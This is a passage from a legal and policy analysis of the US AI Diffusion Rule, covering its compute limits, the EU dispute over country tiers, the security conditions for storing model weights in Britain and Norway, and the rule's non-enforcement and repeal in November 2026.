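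BIS measured computing power as the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. There were three limits:

| Limit | Companies covered | Do chips in Britain and Norway count as outside? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25% outside the trusted tier | All UVEUs | No |
| At most 7% in any one country outside the trusted tier | All UVEUs | No |
| At most 50% outside the United States | UVEUs based in the United States | Yes |

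A hypothetical US company has 10 billion TPP: 5.5 billion in the United States, 3 billion in Britain and Norway, and 1.5 billion in middle-group countries. Although 45% of its computing power is outside the United States, only 15% is outside the trusted tier, well below the 25% limit. The 7% per-country limit means that the company must spread that 15% over at least three countries.

The company could add another 1 billion TPP in Norway, which would bring its total to 11 billion and its foreign share to 50%. It would then have to build more in the United States before expanding further abroad, though the larger total would slightly increase the amount it could place in the middle group.

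A British UVEU could have placed all of its chips in Norway, because only US companies had to keep half of their computing power in the United States.

The 50% limit did not apply to every US company. The AIA exception had no such limit, so a US company that built only in trusted countries could have used it and never sought UVEU status. In effect, companies accepted the limit in exchange for easier access to the middle group. The limit was based on where chips were located, so copying weights to Norway did not use up any of the allowance. A developer that rented servers would not have counted their chips either, because the cloud company owned them.

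### The dispute over the country tiers

The list included Britain and Norway, which are not members of the European Union, but omitted seventeen of the EU's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen omitted members as Poland, Hungary, Czechia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, the three Baltic states, Austria, Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Portugal.

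Two members of the European Commission objected to the rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released it. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they argued that unlimited sales of advanced chips to the EU would serve American economic and security interests. They pointed to close cooperation on security and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and hoped to work with the next one.

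DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, complained that the measures did not treat all EU members or all NATO allies equally. NATO membership did not determine which countries were on the list, since Poland and Portugal belong to NATO but were left off, while Ireland was included without being a member.

Members of the European Parliament were more concerned about the EU's single market, in which goods and services are supposed to move freely between member states. The rule could have interfered with this. To buy chips under the AIA exception, a German company had to certify that it would not send them to a company located outside the trusted tier without BIS's permission, which would seem to cover its own subsidiary in Warsaw. A Norwegian company could receive chips in Germany under AIA, but the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not.

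The effect on weights was a little different from the effect on chips. A German company could have stored a controlled model at a suitable facility in Poland under paragraph (a)(3), but a Polish company could not have received a copy without a licence, even for use in Germany. The Commission's statement was about chips and did not mention this difference.

The US government does not appear to have replied publicly to the Commission's objection. Its only known justification is the rule's two criteria, which concern preventing diversion and having a suitable environment for AI. These could support treating EU members differently, because although members share rules on dual-use exports, national authorities issue the licences and do most of the enforcement. BIS might reasonably trust some of them more than others.

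But BIS did not show that it had found such differences. A company can also move chips from Germany to a less trusted member state without a customs check, so weak enforcement in one member state to some extent affects them all. The middle-group caps were not tailored to national risks either. Poland had the same default allowance as India, which has many times its population.

BIS dropped the three-tier framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS objected to the burden the rule placed on businesses. This removed the cause of the dispute but left undecided whether the seventeen countries should have qualified.

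The argument resumed in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered the US developer Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Virkkunen repeated her words from the previous year and that the Commission warned against measures that discriminate between partners. The Trump administration lifted the restrictions after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), published on 1 July.

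## The security conditions for storing weights abroad

A US developer that used License Exception AIA to keep a controlled model in Britain or Norway had to meet the same storage conditions there as in India. Some of BIS's explanations imply otherwise, but the wording of section 740.27 leaves little doubt.

### Whether the conditions reached Britain and Norway

The general authorization in section 740.27(a) covers only "the items identified in paragraphs (a)(1) and (a)(2)(i)", which do not include weights. Weights fall under paragraph (a)(3). The eCFR text of that paragraph requires them to be stored in "a facility that complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18" of supplement no. 10 to part 748, whatever country the facility is in.

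No other paragraph covered exports to Norway without conditions, although the word "also" in paragraph (a)(3) might suggest that one did. If (a)(3) had not applied to Norway, the developer would have needed a licence to store its weights there but not in India, which BIS cannot have intended.

Supplement no. 10 gives the narrower reading some support. Paragraph 8, in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, limits where companies with validated end user status may keep controlled weights. They may use facilities in the trusted tier, or facilities outside it "provided" that a trusted company owns or operates them and that they comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. Both conditions most naturally apply only to the facilities outside the tier. However, paragraph 8 restricts what validated companies may do with weights and does not authorize exports. AIA was the only licence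 exception for weights, so even a validated company would have needed it, or a licence, to send a copy to Norway.

The preamble contains evidence for both readings. The passage about heightened risks favors the narrower one, and Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* follows it. Other passages favor the broader one, since BIS wanted the most advanced US models "stored outside the United States only under stringent security conditions" and expected security measures to be a condition of its licence exceptions for "particularly low-risk destinations". The regulation is clearer than the preamble, so a developer that ignored the conditions in Norway would have been taking a considerable risk.

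Copies in the United States were outside the conditions, because AIA deals only with exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

### Origins in the Validated End User program

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed these conditions for more than model weights. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened the existing validated end user (VEU) program to data centers abroad. The Diffusion Rule split this part of the program into universal and national versions and added supplement no. 10, whose 19 paragraphs set out what a VEU had to do.

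BIS seems to have written the supplement mainly with the middle group of countries in mind. Paragraph 1 calls for a credible plan to operate securely in a destination outside the trusted tier. A summary on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 as baseline obligations for validated end users.

AIA applied those three paragraphs to any facility that held controlled weights, "regardless of whether the facility is designated as a VEU". This reads a little awkwardly because the paragraphs still place every duty on "the VEU", and an ordinary Norwegian data center is not a VEU. AIA left out the other 16 paragraphs, including those on BIS audits (11), Chinese and other D:5 ownership (13), secure shipment of chips (16) and disposal of old chips (17).

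### Paragraph 14: the building and its computers

The main requirement in paragraph 14 is compliance with NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal computer systems. The controls range from password rules to fire protection. An organization picks a set of controls to match the sensitivity of its data rather than adopting the whole catalogue.

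BIS chose the more than 400 security controls associated with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the program through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, and High is its most demanding level for unclassified data. An operator has to document how it meets each control, encrypt data, require more than one proof of identity at login, scan continually for vulnerabilities, and keep plans for responding to an attack.

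Paragraph 14 then names nine further NIST controls:

- AC-3(7): a person's role determines what they can access.
- AT-2(1): security training includes practical exercises, such as fake phishing emails.
- CA-8(3): testers try to get past the physical entrances to the building.
- CM-7(4): the operator blocks a list of forbidden programs.
- CM-11(2): only users with special privileges can install software.
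- IR-4(14): a security operations center watches for incidents and responds to them.
- PE-3(3): guards control the entrances at all hours.
- PM-3: the organization budgets for security.
- PS-7: contractors follow the operator's personnel security rules.

The operator also had to classify both the weights and any proprietary training techniques under FIPS 199, the US government standard for rating how much harm a security failure would cause. BIS required the top rating, "high", for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that a failure in any of them could have severe or catastrophic effects. The reason for this rating is less obvious for availability than for confidentiality, since the developer has other copies of the model and an outage in Norway would mostly inconvenience its customers.

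Every year, an independent assessor had to attest that the facility met the NIST requirements, and the attestation had to be available to BIS. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have already taken a cloud provider through High-level certification. These conditions would have limited a Norwegian operator to a fairly small group of firms, most of which work in the American market.

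The physical requirements prohibited windows in the server rooms. The operator needed either a roving guard patrol at all times or an intrusion detection system around the perimeter, with a response within 15 minutes. An operator that chose the detection system would still have needed guards at the entrances under PE-3(3).

BIS also cited three sections of Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05, a Department of Defense manual on building the secure rooms where US officials handle highly classified intelligence, including their walls, doors and alarms. An existing data center might have had to rebuild parts of its server halls to comply, although citing three sections is much less demanding than requiring the operator to build such a room.

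The rest of paragraph 14 is less specific. It calls for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, and a security plan that considers who might attack, where the site is vulnerable, how likely an attack is and what it would cost.

### Paragraph 15: protecting the weights themselves

Paragraph 15 required operators to follow "all best practices" in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency published in April 2024 with partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The sheet recommends checking before using a model that nobody has altered it, isolating the storage that holds the weights, securing the interfaces through which users reach the model, and logging users' activity. Operators also had to take the recommended actions for each of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals cited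 in the sheet. The goals come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and cover basics such as keeping an inventory of equipment and collecting logs.

Both documents are advisory. Turning them into legal conditions would probably have caused disputes, because much of the sheet's advice leaves room for judgment and an exporter could not easily prove that a facility followed all of it.

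BIS added three rules of its own for 4E091 weights. The first required the weights to be stored on dedicated devices that no other organization used or kept data on, which excluded ordinary shared cloud storage.

The other two rules limited how quickly data could leave. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and cap its output rate at what its legitimate purpose required. If someone could extract the weights through the interface within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API (a channel that accepts only certain kinds of request, such as queries to the model), and the operator had to secure it against attempts to extract the model.

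Take a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, which makes a file of 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.7 million seconds, so the limit works out as follows:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,700,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

The rule's limit on transfer speed is roughly 32,000 tokens per second, if a token averages four bytes. A busy service could easily exceed that, but its customers would normally use a narrow API. The limit matters more for engineers' connections. Over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief with an administrator's access could copy the whole weights file in less than five hours. The operator would have had to slow that connection to about a thousandth of its speed or replace it with an API that could not return the weights.

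This rule has some gaps. It sets the limit for each interface separately, so a thief with access to three connections, each capped at 100,000 bytes per second, could take the file in about 77 days. A thief might also compress the weights first. At four bits per parameter, the file shrinks to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, and the safe rate falls to about 32,000 bytes per second. Paragraph 15 does not specify which version of the file the operator should use to calculate the limit.

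The rule may also be too broad if taken literally. A server has to load the weights from storage into its processors at high speed before it can answer queries, and the link it uses is arguably an interface that gives access to the weights. BIS presumably did not mean to slow this link down, but the paragraph contains no exception for it.

### Paragraph 18: vetting staff

Under paragraph 18, the operator needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the facility or its systems. This would include engineers who log in from California as well as technicians on site. Stricter rules applied to anyone who could enter the data center without an escort:

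- The operator had to check them against US sanctions lists.
- It was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List or a sanctions list.
- Anyone who had worked for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needed further vetting for continuing ties or obligations.

The test is based on employment history rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked for Norwegian companies would face no special bar. A refugee in Norway whom the Syrian or Eritrean army had conscripted would be excluded, because both countries are in group D:5 and the paragraph has no exception for compulsory or long-past service. The paragraph also gives no guidance for operators if local employment or privacy law prevents such checks.

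The operator also had to run an insider threat program in line with CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. The guide advises organizations to decide which assets matter most, train staff to recognize and report worrying behavior, and set up a team from departments such as security, personnel and legal to assess the reports.

### Who was responsible and how BIS could check

The developer, as the exporter, bore the main legal risk because, as Perkins Coie advised, it had to make sure the facility was secure before using the exception (AIA). If the facility did not meet the security conditions, the exception did not apply and the developer had exported its weights without a licence.

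In practice, the host would have had to do much of the work of meeting the security conditions. AIA did not require the host to sign anything for BIS, so the developer would have needed to put the conditions into its contract with the host. The host could still have been liable if it knowingly misled the developer about its security and so helped cause a violation.

The VEU program divides responsibility more clearly. In its FAQ, BIS recognized that one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and others may provide physical or digital security. The owner of the chips applies for VEU status, and BIS may ask it for written assurances from the other companies. If a different company operates the chips, the owner and the operator both need to be VEUs. AIA had no such procedure for weights.

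The regulation also does not specify how long the exporter's duty lasted. It refers to where the weights "will be stored", which suggests a continuing condition. But BIS did not explain whether it would be a violation if a facility met every requirement on the day of the export and failed its assessment a year later, or how quickly the developer would then have to act.

BIS had limited means of checking compliance with these conditions. Since AIA required no report or certification for weights, the agency might not have known where they were stored. Once it knew, it could ask for the yearly attestation and the exporter's records. But the attestation covered only the NIST requirements, so nobody had to certify the rate limits in paragraph 15 or the staff checks in paragraph 18, except where they overlapped with NIST controls.

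A VEU had to report any failure to BIS, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its facilities under paragraph 11, but AIA did not apply that paragraph to other hosts. Inspecting an ordinary Norwegian site would have required the cooperation of the operator and presumably of the Norwegian government. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, notes that Commerce alone is responsible for enforcing these regulations and investigating violations, so no other US agency could have carried out these checks instead.

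### A US lab at a site in Norway

Suppose a US lab wants to run its trillion-parameter model at a British company's data center in Norway. The lab will own the servers, and the British operator will supply the building, power and guards. The model falls under 4E091, and both companies are headquartered in trusted-tier countries.

They would probably begin by dividing up the requirements:

| Requirement | Lab | Operator |
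|---|---|---|
| NIST controls | Servers, software and accounts | Building and site network |
| Yearly attestation | Covers its own systems | Covers the site |
| Guards, windows and construction | Checks compliance | Responsible |
| Dedicated devices and rate limits | Responsible | No access to the weights |
| Usage logs | Responsible | Keeps entry records |
| Staff vetting | Its engineers | Technicians, guards and contractors |

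An assessor then compares the site with paragraph 14. In early 2025 a cloud provider normally needed a US federal agency as a sponsor to get FedRAMP authorization, and a Norwegian data center without American government customers would have struggled to find one. Paragraph 14 seems to avoid this problem because it requires compliance "consistent with" FedRAMP High and an assessor's attestation, not FedRAMP authorization itself. The British operator might still need to fit new doors, block up windows and hire more guards.

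The lab sets up its servers so that engineers can manage them without being able to download the weights quickly. Because it owns the machines, it can meet the dedicated-device rule fairly easily. If it rented servers from a cloud company, it would have to reserve whole machines and consider whether the company's management software counted as use by another organization.

The operator checks the employment history of everyone who can enter the server hall unescorted. Other people, such as an electrician called out to a fault, can enter with an escort. The contract requires the operator to renew its attestation each year, report security failures, and let the lab inspect the site. The lab then copies the weights to Norway under AIA and keeps its evidence in case BIS asks for it.

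Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 would not disqualify an operator with an Indian parent company, since none of them contains a headquarters test. The lab would need to ensure that the operator could never obtain a usable copy of the weights, because an Indian-owned company could not receive them under AIA. A Chinese parent would be harder to accommodate. Anyone who had previously worked for the parent itself would need extra vetting before entering alone. The operator's other employees would not need it merely because of the parent, since paragraph 18 depends on where an employer is headquartered, not who owns it. AIA did not apply the ownership rules in paragraph 13, but paragraph 18 describes its own rules as "in addition to" those in paragraph 13, and BIS might have argued that this wording made the ownership rules apply.

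If an operator had refused these terms, the lab's main choices would have been to find another site or to apply for a licence and try to persuade BIS that other safeguards were good enough.

### The compliance date

BIS gave facilities until 15 January 2026 to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, eight months longer than companies had for the rest of the rule. The delay made sense for operators that had to alter buildings and hire assessors, but until the deadline a developer could have sent controlled weights abroad under AIA without any of the new security measures. The developer would presumably have had to move or delete any copies still in facilities that did not meet the conditions by then.

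Nobody had to comply with the storage conditions. They were due to apply in January 2026, but the Commerce Department announced the end of the rule in a press release on 13 May 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The conditions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the January date passed, but they were not enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's formal rescission ten months later. As a result, no assessor's report or enforcement case shows what BIS would have accepted as compliance.

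### Comparison with RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research organization RAND published in 2024, is the best-known attempt to work out what protecting weights requires. It sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a more capable kind of attacker. RAND described the attackers partly by their resources. At SL3, they are roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. At SL4, they are about a hundred people with a year and $10 million, and at SL5, about a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion.

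RAND's report came out before supplement no. 10 and does not assess it, so the last column of this table is only an estimate:

| Level | Attacker | Would paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Very likely |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Probably, in most cases |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in routine operations | Doubtful |
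| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | No |

BIS required, in some form, much of what RAND recommends for SL3, including hardened interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program and several layers of defense. A criminal group that stole a customer's password would get access only to the narrow API. A dishonest technician could not easily carry off a disk unnoticed or send the weights out over a slow connection.

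The BIS conditions omit or weaken other parts of RAND's advice for that level. RAND recommends that developers keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. BIS set conditions for each foreign facility but did not limit how many a developer could use, so a lab could have stored copies in twenty countries if every site complied. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a processor works on it. The three paragraphs do not mention this, and without it an attacker who takes control of a server may be able to read the weights from memory.

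A foreign intelligence service can also exploit software flaws unknown to the maker, tamper with equipment before delivery, or recruit an employee with a clean record. The employment checks in paragraph 18 would catch a former Chinese official but not a Norwegian technician with gambling debts, whom the insider threat program would have to identify. AIA left out the supplement's rules on guarding chips in transit, so the main defense against sabotaged hardware was the general duty to detect tampering.

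For SL5, RAND proposes measures such as physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and completely isolated networks for sensitive work. The six-month rule has a similar aim to the bandwidth limits, but an operator could meet it with software settings, which a sufficiently skilled attacker might change. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security might soon require investment well beyond existing plans, and BIS's conditions would not have provided adequate security against the most capable attackers.

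BIS introduced the control largely to keep advanced models from countries such as China, whose intelligence services are among the attackers at the top two levels. The conditions would have protected weights better against a terrorist group, the other threat BIS described, because such a group is unlikely to have comparable resources without help from a state or a criminal supplier.

Even a perfectly secure site in Norway would have protected only the copy stored there. An attacker could have targeted the same model on the developer's servers in the United States, where the conditions did not apply, or stolen the knowledge needed to train a similar one. Paragraph 14 gave proprietary training techniques the same high security rating as weights, but a later RAND report found such knowledge much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

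## What lapsed in May 2025 and what lapsed in November 2026

The Diffusion Rule lost its practical force in May 2025 but remained law for another eighteen months, until 19 November 2026.

Many accounts call the May 2025 announcement a rescission, among them Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. This blurs the difference between three things an agency can do:

- **Announce a rescission.** The agency tells the public that it plans to repeal a rule. The rule stays as it was.
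- **Decline to enforce the rule.** The agency stops investigating and penalizing violations. The requirements are still law, and the agency can change its mind.
- **Remove the rule from the regulations.** The agency issues a new rule that deletes or replaces the old provisions, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only this step changes the law.

Commerce took the first two steps together in May 2025.

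### From the press release to the repeal

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Because BIS had delayed compliance until 15 May, no exporter had yet needed a licence for model weights when Commerce dropped the rule.

Commerce issued its press release in two versions, a PDF dated 12 May and a web page dated 13 May. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce described the rescission as "announced" on the web page and "initiated" in the PDF. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Commerce also planned to publish a notice formalizing the rescission and to write a replacement rule.

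The formal rescission took a long time. BIS (2025) listed "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned rules, but an agenda entry has no legal effect. A different BIS rule, on chip exports to China, took effect on 15 January 2026, the day the storage conditions for weights fell due. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the Diffusion Rule was still in the EAR.

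Under the new chip rule, if a Chinese buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to verify that nobody would pass on weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS was therefore still writing controls on some weights while it declined to enforce its main weight control.

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the announced rescission to Congress. GAO wrote to Commerce in December, received a reply on 30 January 2026 and issued its decision on 12 May. BIS formally rescinded the rule six months later.

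### How GAO reached its decision

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. If a resolution of disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force and, as Pillsbury explains, the agency cannot issue another rule in substantially the same form.

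Commerce argued that its press release only announced the start of a rulemaking process. GAO accepted this for the planned rescission, because Commerce had not taken the several steps needed to repeal the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. GAO compared the plan with a 2024 case in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance for comment. GAO did not treat that draft as a rule because it had changed nobody's rights or obligations. It concluded that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review either.

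The order not to enforce the rule was different, because Commerce had already put it into practice. GAO compared the order with the definition of a rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, which the Congressional Review Act adopts:

1. A rule is a statement by an agency. Commerce had made the announcement using its own powers over export controls and was not merely passing on a decision by the president.
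2. It applies generally or to particular parties, and to the future. The order covered everyone subject to the Diffusion Rule from that day on.
3. It implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or describes how the agency works. Commerce had changed its policy and told its staff to follow the new one.

Commerce objected that its enforcement policy was not final, relying on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court considered when an agency's action is final enough for a court to review. GAO answered that this test governs lawsuits against agencies, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress. GAO also found that the order was not provisional, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or identified any later step at which it might reconsider.

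The act has three exceptions. GAO quickly dismissed two of them because the order did not single out a particular company and was not about the agency's management or staff. The two sides had more to argue about with the third, which covers rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of parties outside the agency.

Commerce presented the order as a choice about how to use its enforcement powers, and cited two GAO decisions. One, from 2018, concerned a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. The other, from 2023, concerned the end of a program that made some migrants wait in Mexico for their immigration hearings. In both cases GAO had found that immigration law, and so the migrants' legal rights, had not changed.

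GAO instead compared the order with a case it had decided in January 2026. The National Credit Union Administration had announced in a press statement that some credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. GAO had treated this as a substantial change for the credit unions, even though it removed a duty. Commerce had similarly suspended the Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements for a whole industry. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the order as an internal matter.

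GAO also held that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, which is in some tension with this reasoning. If the rule was in effect, exporters had the same formal duties before and after the press release, and their position looks rather like that of the migrants.

GAO's discussion of student loans gives a partial answer. The Education Department had suspended penalties for missed payments for twelve months, and GAO found that this did not change borrowers' obligations. They still owed the money, interest kept accruing and the penalties were due to return. Commerce, by contrast, had set no end date and was acting as if the Diffusion Rule were already gone, so exporters could plan around that in a way borrowers could not. The distinction seems reasonable, though it depends more on how Commerce behaved than on what the law required.

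### What followed from the decision

Under GAO's reading, Commerce should have submitted its enforcement policy to Congress before putting it into effect. Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained in force and that companies had no legally valid exemption from it. GAO had confirmed that BIS had not submitted the press release, and BIS had not said whether it would.

GAO cannot force an agency to submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act restricts what courts can do when an agency fails to submit one. The decision mattered mainly because it gave Congress a chance to act. Warren had its text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The Senate has previously treated such a printing as the start of the period for a disapproval resolution.

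A resolution would have cancelled the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but it would have needed the signature of President Trump, whose administration had adopted the policy, or enough votes to override his veto. The policy stayed in effect until the repeal.

### A copy sent to Britain in December 2025

A hypothetical US lab has a closed model that fell under ECCN 4E091. In December 2025, without a licence, it copies the weights to its own servers in an ordinary London data center that has none of the security measures in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. On paper, the export is lawful only if it qualifies for License Exception AIA.

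The transfer probably qualified. The lab was based in the United States and the weights were going to Britain, which met the headquarters and location tests in the eCFR text. The data center did not meet the storage conditions, but nobody had to comply with those until 15 January 2026.

The lab's position became less secure after that date, because BIS never explained how the conditions applied to copies already abroad. If the lab left the December copy where it was, it could argue that it had met every condition in force on the day of the export. Sending a new version of the model to the same building in March 2026 would have been a separate export, and the lab would have needed a licence because the facility clearly did not meet the conditions.

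An export in late 2025 was therefore more likely to fail to qualify for AIA because of who received the weights. If the lab instead gave a copy to the London branch of an Indian company without a licence, it violated the EAR as they then stood, because AIA did not cover such a recipient.

BIS had told its officials to ignore violations of this kind, so the lab faced little immediate danger. The greater risk was that a later government would decide to pursue them.

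### How long the exposure lasts

Pillsbury pointed out that the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, has a five-year limitation period. The government could therefore bring a case over the December 2025 export until December 2030, almost two years into the next presidential term.

The formal rescission may not end this exposure. A repeal normally applies from its effective date, and the summary of the November 2026 rule contains no amnesty for earlier exports. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for violating a wartime price regulation that the government had since revoked.

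General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, in section 736.2(b)(10), could make other people and companies liable. It forbids anyone to sell, transfer, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. An engineer who maintains the Indian company's copy, or a British data center that stores it, could break this rule if they know that the lab had no licence.

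Each of these acts could be a separate violation with its own five-year period. The prohibition also depends on whether a violation has occurred, not on whether the item would need a licence today. On that wording, the London copy might remain a problem even though 4E091 is gone.

General Prohibition 10 also forbids a company to "dispose of" the file, which could rule out the simplest solution, deleting it and sending a new one. It would be odd for BIS to punish a company for deleting weights, but a cautious lab could first ask for permission, which BIS can grant under section 764.5. BIS has not explained how the prohibition applies to a file that anyone can erase and replace in a few hours.

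### Relying on the press release

The lab's best defense would be that it relied on the government's announcement. Courts sometimes refuse to punish people for conduct that a responsible official told them was legal. Commerce had publicly ordered its staff not to enforce the rule, and GAO noted that the press release referred to the rule's requirements in the past tense. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably claim reliance.

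The government could reply that promising not to enforce a rule is different from saying that breaking it is lawful. Commerce had also said that it still had to formalize the rescission, so a careful reader should have known that the rule was in force.

Reliance would probably help most against criminal charges, because the government has to prove that the violation was willful. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, although it could hardly ignore its own announcement when setting the amount. The argument is also stronger for an export in December 2025 than for one in June 2026, because by June GAO had published its decision, including Commerce's acknowledgment that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

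It was hard to tell what the press release had suspended, as a dispute over chips shows. In May 2025 Kirkland & Ellis reasoned that the rules predating the Diffusion Rule remained in effect. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of those rules, and the press release did not restore their earlier wording. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that this led companies to ask whether non-enforcement also covered the older restriction on selling advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

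On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began circulating in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. BIS responded on Sunday 31 May with its guidance that the restriction still applied. According to Tech Times, BIS said it had enforced the restriction continuously since November 2023, while administration officials argued over whether BIS policy had left a gap. A company that had read the press release broadly could face penalties for sales it had thought the rule didn't cover.

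Weights do not raise the same difficulty, because BIS had no earlier control on them to enforce in place of the Diffusion Rule. BIS also never suggested it was still enforcing 4E091. The lab in the example therefore has a better reliance argument than a chip distributor would, and a case against it seems unlikely. Even so, Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking weight exports against the Diffusion Rule while it remained in the regulations.

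### What BIS removed and what it kept

In the November 2026 rule, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule and introduced new controls on large-scale remote access to chips and on chip exports to five countries outside Europe.

Gayed's (2026) article for investors, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists each deletion and describes the repeal as complete. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports more cautiously that BIS removed "most" of the rule, including 4E091 and several licence exceptions, but kept two provisions on chips. The table combines the two accounts.

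| Provision | Status from May 2025 | Status from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for weights | In the regulations, not enforced | Removed |
| Licence requirement for weights, section 742.6 | In the regulations, not enforced | Removed |
| Foreign direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l) | In the regulations, not enforced | Removed |
| Definition of "model weights", section 772.1 | In the regulations | Removed |
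| Red Flag 28, on training models for customers based outside the trusted tier | In the regulations, not enforced | Removed |
| License Exception AIA, section 740.27 | In the regulations, but exporters of weights had little practical need for it | Removed |
| Country list, supplement no. 5 to part 740 | In the regulations, with little practical effect | Removed |
| Storage conditions for weights under AIA | In the regulations, not enforced | Ended with AIA |
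| License Exception LPP, for small orders of chips, section 740.29 | In the regulations | Removed |
| Data center validated end user program, section 748.15 | In the regulations | Removed |
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | In the regulations; BIS said it enforced only the older restrictions | Replaced with requirements for particular destinations |
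| License Exception ACM, for chip manufacturing | In the regulations, validity unclear | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, section 734.9(h) | In the regulations, validity unclear | Kept |

The repeal removed the control-list entry for model weights, the licence requirement and the exception, so a lab no longer has to work out whether its model passed 10^26 training operations or whether a building in Norway has the required guards. The deletion of section 734.9(l) matters most to foreign developers. If a Norwegian company trains a model in Norway on American-designed chips, the use of those chips no longer by itself brings the weights under the EAR.

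Britain and Norway also lost their place on the list of trusted destinations when BIS abolished the list and its privileges. This did not downgrade them, because BIS also abolished the worldwide requirements that had made those privileges valuable. The older Country Groups remain.

BIS started the data center program in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule. According to Gayed, BIS removed the whole framework for data centers from section 748.15. If so, operators can no longer use the original program or the January 2025 additions to it.

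Both provisions that BIS kept concern hardware. License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) covers certain shipments that companies make while developing and producing advanced chips. BIS also kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule gave section 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. Chips made in Taiwan and installed in a Norwegian data center can therefore still be subject to the EAR, even though the control on model weights is gone.

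There may also be smaller remnants of the Diffusion Rule in part 750 of the EAR, which covers how BIS processes licence applications. The rule amended part 750, but that part was not among the ten BIS amended in November 2026.

The repeal took effect the day it was published, although BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. BIS would now have to issue another rule to control weights in the same way again. Between May 2025 and November 2026, it could have revived the old control by telling its officials to start enforcing it.

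## Which US rules apply now to models hosted in Britain and Norway

In almost every case, a US company can now copy the weights of a closed frontier model to its own servers in Britain or Norway without a licence from BIS. The rules that could still apply mostly concern who else receives a copy, what they do with it, and who uses the chips.

### How closed weights are classified

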